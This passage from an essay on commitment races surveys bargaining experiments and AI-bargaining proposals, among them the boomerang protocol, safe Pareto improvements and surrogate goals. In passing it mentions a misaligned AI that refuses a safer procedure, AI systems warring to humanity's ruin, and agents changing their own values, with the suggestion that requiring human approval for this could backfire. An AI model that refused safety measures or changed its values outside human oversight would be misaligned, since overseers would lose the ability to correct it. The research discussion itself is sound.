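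*Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen, 2007) reports that no responder wrote that contract. Responders rewarded delegates for securing substantial shares, and their own share rose from 39.2% of the money to 48.8%, while the proposers' share fell from 49.2% to 39.4%. Here the responders' gain came from the proposers, since about 12% of the money was still wasted. When the proposer couldn't see the contract, hiring a delegate reduced the responder's share, because proposers expected delegates to accept lower offers.

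Proposers gained from using delegates too, although theory doesn't predict this. If the responder refused an offer, neither the proposer nor the delegate was paid, and Fershtman and Gneezy concluded that the delegate acted as a kind of hostage. Responders were less willing to punish a low offer when doing so would hurt an innocent person, and proposers took advantage of this by having their delegates offer less. To deter such offers, a responder has to be willing to refuse them even though the delegate will be harmed.

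### Choosing not to look

Poulsen tested the blindfold defence with 254 participants in Copenhagen. Two players divided 100 points. The first demanded a share, then the second did, and both got nothing if the demands added up to more than 100. A second player who saw the first demand could only take what was left or leave both players with nothing. In one version, the second player could choose in advance not to see the demand, and the first player knew the second player's choice.

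In the first round, over 60% of second players wanted to look at the first player's demand, but by the fifteenth fewer than 15% did. They had good reason to change, because they earned less when they looked. When the second player looked, the first demanded 63 points on average and the second earned about 31. (Poulsen's text gives 34.6, but 31.2 fits his totals.) When the second player refused to look, nine in ten first players demanded exactly 50, and the second player earned 46.

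Second players who chose to look at the demand did even worse than those who had no choice. In a version where the second player always saw the demand, first players asked for 60 points and second players earned 34.6. First players asked for more when the second player chose to look, apparently because they took that choice as a sign that the player would give in.

Refusing to look helped only when the other player could see that choice. In another version, the first player didn't learn whether the second had chosen to look, and demanded about 60 points either way. Second players who refused to look still asked for about 49, so the two demands usually clashed. They earned only 21 points on average, compared with 34 for those who looked, which fits Schelling's point that a hidden commitment gives up flexibility for nothing. People worked out the better choice much faster in this version, and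 over 80% of them looked.

Proposers can also protect themselves by not finding out what the responder has committed to. Poulsen describes an experiment he ran with Tan in 2006, in which responders committed to a smallest acceptable offer and proposers decided whether to learn what it was. Many proposers chose not to know and offered half. Many of those who did look refused to give up most of the money, even when the responder had committed to accepting nothing less. People resist greedy commitments from responders as well as greedy offers from proposers, which may be why so few responders make such commitments.

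### Do spoken threats work?

Most people can't bind themselves and can only say what they intend to do. In the draft paper *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) studied whether that is enough. In one version of their game, the first player can end the game by taking $7 and leaving the second player $13, or can grab $17 and leave $3. After a grab, the second player can accept the $3 or punish, which leaves both with nothing. The 294 participants played ten versions with different amounts, and in half the sessions the second player could send a message first.

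Messages raised the percentage of first players who left the larger amount from 41% to 58%. Just over half of the messages contained a threat to punish grabbing. In the simpler versions of the game, 66% of first players shared after a threat, against 46% after other messages.

Second players who had made a threat also punished more often. They punished 43% of the grabs they faced, compared with 18% for those who had sent some other message. But the second players chose their own messages, so those who already meant to punish may have been more likely to make a threat.

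Dufwenberg and colleagues attribute the follow-through to frustrated anger, which grows with the gap between what people expected and what they can still get. A second player who expected the first to grab isn't frustrated by the $3 and takes it. A second player who made a threat and expected it to work was counting on $13, so a grab leaves that player $10 short. If each dollar of frustration makes the player dislike each dollar of the other's winnings by 0.02, accepting is worth 3 − 0.02 × 10 × 17, or −0.40, and punishing is better. Anger could therefore make people carry out a refusal that no longer benefits them, even without a contract or a theory of rational policies.

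But anger can back up an unfair demand as well as a fair one. The threats in this experiment defended divisions that gave the threatener between $11 and $15 of $20, depending on the version, so a fair-split responder would not have made them. First players seem to have taken the unfairness into account. In the simpler game, 85% of first players who received a message shared when that meant keeping $9 of the $20, but only 25% did when it meant keeping $5. Punishing also cost the second player more in the $5 version, so unfairness may not fully explain the difference.

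The threats deterred first players more than the actual rate of punishment justified. Second players would have had to punish about 59% of the time to make grabbing $17 worse on average than keeping $7. In the sessions with messages, they punished less often than that in all ten versions, so a first player who grabbed would have earned more on average than one who shared. First players couldn't know this in advance, since they saw only a message and the results of their own earlier rounds.

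No responder in these experiments could choose a probability of refusing and show it to the other side before the offer. The students in Qi and colleagues' study saw acceptance probabilities, but a computer had set them. A direct test of graduated refusal would let responders publish a schedule like Arbital's and use a visible die to follow it. It would also need players who disagree about what is fair, because graduated and hard refusal lead to the same deals when everyone settles on half.

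## What can limit the damage when commitments clash?

Suppose two parties have each bound themselves to take $7 of the same $10. Neither can back down, so both get nothing. The fair-split policy may discourage such demands, but it can't recover any of the money once both sides have made them. Some proposals aim to save part of it, but the parties have to adopt them before the clash, so they could race over these as well.

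### Commitments with conditions

A party could commit to a procedure instead of a number. A commenter under Kokotajlo's post suggested that agents commit to agreeing on the facts when they meet, using what they know by then, and then applying a bargaining solution such as Nash's or Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

An agent that commits to a procedure, such as splitting the gain equally, can bind itself early without later acting on mistaken beliefs. In the used-car sale, suppose the buyer believes that the owner values the car at $5,000 and commits early to paying no more than $6,500. If the owner actually values it at $6,600, the sale fails, although the car is worth $8,000 to the buyer. A buyer who had committed to splitting the gain equally, whatever it turned out to be, would buy the car for $7,300.

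This doesn't help if the two sides commit to different solutions. The commenter recognized this and added that the sides might also disagree about how to establish the facts. One remedy would be to follow the procedure unless the other side gives reasons that convince a trusted "deliberation module", a part of the agent that examines arguments. Kokotajlo liked this idea, provided that the module reasons from general principles and not from what would work best against this opponent. Otherwise the opponent could bully the module just as it could bully the agent.

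Another commenter's agent would punish whatever fits its definition of bullying, but make an exception for a standard of fairness that it had honestly never thought of. Open-minded updatelessness applies a similar idea to updateless agents. When such an agent discovers a possibility it had never conceived of, it follows the policy it would have chosen had it known of the possibility from the start. An exception like this might prevent the war between Kokotajlo's two AI systems, which define bullying differently, but only if at least one of them had never thought of the other's standard.

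Kokotajlo saw two risks in deciding how much the imagined earlier self should know. If it knows too much, including that threats are likely, it will decide to give in, and others can bully the agent. If it knows too little, it will make commitments that look stupid in retrospect.

The agent may also not have time to use its exception. The second commenter imagined a car dealer whose offer expires if the buyer thinks for more than ten computing cycles. Similarly, someone who simulates the agent for 100 cycles won't see it correct a mistake on the 101st.

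Kokotajlo's general reply was that a conditional commitment is still a commitment, so the same problem returns when the agent chooses the conditions. Thinking of the right exceptions takes a long time, and an agent that waits until it has found them all may commit too late.

Suppose each party in the $10 game commits to demanding $7, and can include an exception that drops the demand if the other side has also committed. If both include the exception, they can split the money evenly. If only one does, it gets $3 and the other gets $7. If neither does, both get nothing. Choosing whether to include the exception is therefore another game of Chicken, so the race can return.

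AI systems might keep their demands unconditional for the same reason, according to DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, an April 2026 plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies worst-case risks from AI. An opponent that sees a system will back down can exploit this by demanding more.

### A delay before commitments bind

The boomerang protocol gives both sides a last chance to back out. It needs a shared system for recording commitments and when each party made them, such as a blockchain or an international body. Each commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, and the party that made it can withdraw it until then. In Chicken, this is as if the steering wheel a driver threw out of the window flew back and the driver could choose whether to catch it.

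In the designer's example, Alice and Bob each lose 100 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver loses 20 and the other gains 10. The delay is one minute. One second after the start, Alice commits to going straight. Bob does the same a second later, before he has seen her commitment.

Before the delay on their commitment ends, Alice and Bob each send in a sealed decision on whether to withdraw it. A decision can depend on another party's decision only if that party's delay ends earlier, so Bob's can depend on Alice's, but hers can't depend on his. Alice decides not to withdraw, and Bob decides to withdraw unless she does. When they open the decisions, Alice's commitment becomes binding and Bob's lapses. Bob swerves, so they don't crash. He loses 20 and she gains 10.

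Bob can't do better by insisting on going straight. If Alice keeps her commitment, he loses 100 by insisting instead of 20. If she withdraws, he gains 10 whether or not he insists. Alice can work this out, so she has no reason to withdraw.

The seals prevent a second race. If Bob could prove early that he would go straight regardless, Alice would have to give way, so each would try to prove it first. The protocol therefore lets anyone who learns a decision early cancel the commitment, so Bob gains nothing by showing his decision to Alice.

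The delay also gives the parties time to notice less obvious conflicts between their commitments and to look for a better deal. During the delay, Bob offers to declare Alice the braver driver and pay her 1 if they both stop. She would get 11 instead of 10, and he would lose 1 instead of 20. Under a further rule, Bob can let Alice's decision depend on whether he keeps this promise, so she can safely withdraw.

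Bob's offer would create a total gain of 20 but give Alice only 1, so she is like a responder offered 5% in an Ultimatum Game. She can reject it and wait for a better one, but if she waits too long, Bob may not have time to make another. The designer suggested a deadline for offers to reduce this risk.

The protocol prevents many crashes, but it deliberately gives the earlier commitment the advantage, so parties still race to commit first. In the $10 game, if the second party always withdraws, it is a yielding responder, and the first can demand $9. If the second party instead uses graduated refusal, it withdraws just under 5/9 of the time against this demand. That removes the reward for being first, but nearly half of these clashes still destroy the whole $10.

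Parties can also get around the rules. Bob could announce his decision publicly and pay a reliable proxy to seal it for him. He could also go straight regardless in a few early encounters to build a reputation for ruthlessness. And the protocol does not address commitments people make outside the system. Its designer considers adoption the biggest challenge, and thinks parties will accept the rules more readily before they know who would win without them.

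### Safe Pareto improvements

Another approach makes the clash less harmful without changing the demands. A safe Pareto improvement changes how agents bargain so that every party does at least as well as it would have without the change, however the agents would otherwise have played. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022).

In their example, two players send representatives, who each choose whether to make a demand and whether to raise a military. A side with no military loses 5 if the other has one, so by default both raise one. If both then make demands, each player loses 3. Without militaries, the same clash would give each player 1. The players therefore tell their representatives to raise no military and to treat an unarmed clash as if they lost 3.

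The representatives now face the same choice as before, with the same apparent payoffs, so they should make demands in the same cases. But if their demands clash, each player now gains 1 instead of losing 3. The players don't need to estimate how likely a clash is, because the change never leaves them worse off. Both players have to take part, though, since a side that disarmed alone would lose 5.

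*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) extends the idea to agents that do estimate what the other side will do. Each agent submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. The programs can still clash, because if each side thinks the other has probably submitted a program that gives in to unconditional demands, both will submit unconditional demands.

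Their remedy is to add a renegotiation step. With the two $7 demands, each program first checks whether the other can renegotiate. If the other can't, the program acts on its original demand. If both can, they work out that the original demands would leave them with nothing, and each proposes an outcome that is better for both. If the proposals match, they carry them out. Otherwise, they act on their original demands.

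Suppose both propose a fallback of $3 each. They still waste $4, but each gets $3 instead of nothing. Neither has lowered its demand, so each can still get $7 from an opponent that gives in.

The two sides may disagree about the fallback, as they did about the original split. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program announce a set of acceptable fallbacks. Suppose each side accepts any fallback that gives the other at most $3, the amount the other would have got by giving in. The best outcome in both sets is $3 each, so they reach it without needing to agree on what is fair.

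Each set can depend on the other side's program. If it couldn't, a party that added a modest fallback for stubborn opponents might end up with that fallback even against an opponent that would have accepted something better.

Under certain assumptions about what the parties believe, the researchers prove that each party is willing to use such a program and that each then gets at least its worst efficient outcome. In the $10 game, this guarantees nothing if every split is possible, because each player's worst efficient outcome is $0. The guarantee would be $3 if the only possible splits were those that give each player at least $3.

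The guarantee is more valuable when a clash does real damage. In Samin's game of Chicken, a crash costs each driver 100, while the worst efficient outcome for a driver is to swerve alone and lose 1. With the guarantee, two drivers who had both committed to going straight would lose at most 1 each. The researchers also prove that they can't guarantee anything better in general, because some beliefs will leave the parties at this minimum.

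### Why a milder clash can invite harsher demands

A party that expects a fallback has less to fear from a clash, so it may demand more. DiGiovanni's misaligned AI, Clippy, refused to take part in a safer bargaining procedure partly because it feared its opponent would then demand more.

Suppose each party can either hold out for $7 or be flexible. A flexible party accepts $3 from one that holds out, and two flexible parties get $5 each. Without a fallback, two parties that both hold out get nothing, so holding out pays better only if the other side is less than 40% likely to do the same. If each side holds out exactly 40% of the time, both choices earn $4.20 on average.

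With the $3 fallback, holding out earns $7 against a flexible party and $3 against another that holds out, so it never does worse than being flexible. If both sides respond by always holding out, each gets $3, which is $1.20 less than its average without the fallback. If they had kept holding out only 40% of the time, the fallback would have raised each side's average to $4.68.

So the parties benefit reliably only if they bargain as though the fallback didn't exist. DiGiovanni describes two versions of this condition. Under participation independence, a party demands what it would have demanded if the other side hadn't agreed to the fallback. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't agree.

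A party can meet the first condition but not the second. For example, it might demand 60% from everyone because it expects most opponents to have a fallback, even though it would have demanded only 50% from an opponent it knew had none. Opponents without a fallback would then face more clashes than before. DiGiovanni thinks it is still unclear whether the second condition is necessary.

A fallback also changes the calculation for graduated refusal, because a refused demander now gets $3 instead of nothing. If the responder still accepts a $7 demand almost 5/7 of the time, the demander averages about $5.86, more than the $5 from a fair split. To deter the unfair demand, the responder must accept it less than half the time. The responder can safely keep its old acceptance rate only if it knows that the demander ignores the fallback when choosing its demand.

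A surrogate goal might be one way to show this. An agent builds a successor that cares about something the agent considers worthless, and that would concede as much to protect that thing as to protect what the agent values. Suppose Bob's successor treats a pile of tokens as if it were Bob's $10,000. If threatening the tokens costs Alice slightly less, she will threaten them instead of the money, and if she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing he values. DiGiovanni suggests that it may be easier to verify that an agent has changed its goals than to verify what it would have demanded in a situation that never arose.

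### What remains open

DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely. Early systems or their developers might rule these improvements out by accident. For example, developers might forbid a system from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then wiped out humanity, nobody could approve a surrogate goal.

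The 2024 proofs assume that the parties commit independently and that no party responds to an opponent's willingness to renegotiate by bargaining harder. Unpublished work suggests that the core argument doesn't need the first assumption, but the researchers haven't checked this precisely.

That second assumption is doubtful for the published algorithm, which offers its fallback to any opponent using the same kind of program. Such an opponent has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. The obvious fix is to withhold the fallback from anyone who does this, but DiGiovanni hasn't formally confirmed that it works.

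The agenda also includes tests of whether current AI models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. A later post, listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, gives reasons why an agent might still opt out: the incentive to make higher demands, signalling aggressiveness, and the difficulty of choosing among fallbacks.

Agents face some pressure to adopt these measures early too, because surrogate goals arguably work only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments. This race seems less dangerous than a race to commit to demands, since a fallback doesn't by itself take anything from the other side. But who moves first could still matter if one side's early commitment weakens the other's reason to join.

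### Postponing the choice

Kokotajlo suggests that an agent can keep thinking about bargaining in general, but wait to think in detail about hostile opponents' likely commitments until it has found a strategy with good properties. This lets it avoid hasty commitments without first learning about threats it might give in to. However, this approach is itself a kind of commitment, like wearing a blindfold in Chicken.

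Developers could also leave the choice to more capable AI systems, which could leave it to their own successors. In one version, Kokotajlo imagines a wise person with their few faults removed, working in a secure simulated environment with every tool they need and perhaps copies of themselves to help. He thinks such a person would arguably handle commitment races better than any simple decision theory. Dai suggests studying how people become less confused about such problems and teaching an AI to do the same.

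The main objection to waiting is that it may weaken an agent's bargaining position. If an opponent expects the undecided agent to eventually use Arbital's curve, a $7 demand earns the opponent just under $5 on average. But if the opponent sees even a 1% chance that the agent will always yield, it can expect slightly more than a fair split from the same demand. The agent could remove this incentive by deciding now to refuse unfair demands more often, but then it would no longer be postponing that part of the choice.

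Dai pointed to an old argument that might make waiting less of a disadvantage. If the agents reason alike, one that cuts its thinking short should expect the others to do so too, so it can't count on gaining an advantage. But he didn't want developers to have to rely on such an argument when deciding how long an AI should think.

Soto thinks agents will be willing to learn more about each other if they initially believe that doing so is unlikely to weaken their position. Agents that start out more suspicious may never try to learn more, so postponement works best among those that already expect others to cooperate.

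One commenter, apparently DiGiovanni, would leave the choice of bargaining strategy to smarter AI systems but first make sure that something like a safe Pareto improvement is in place. This seems the most sensible division of the work, because those systems may be better at choosing what to demand but can't add a fallback once both sides are bound by clashing commitments.
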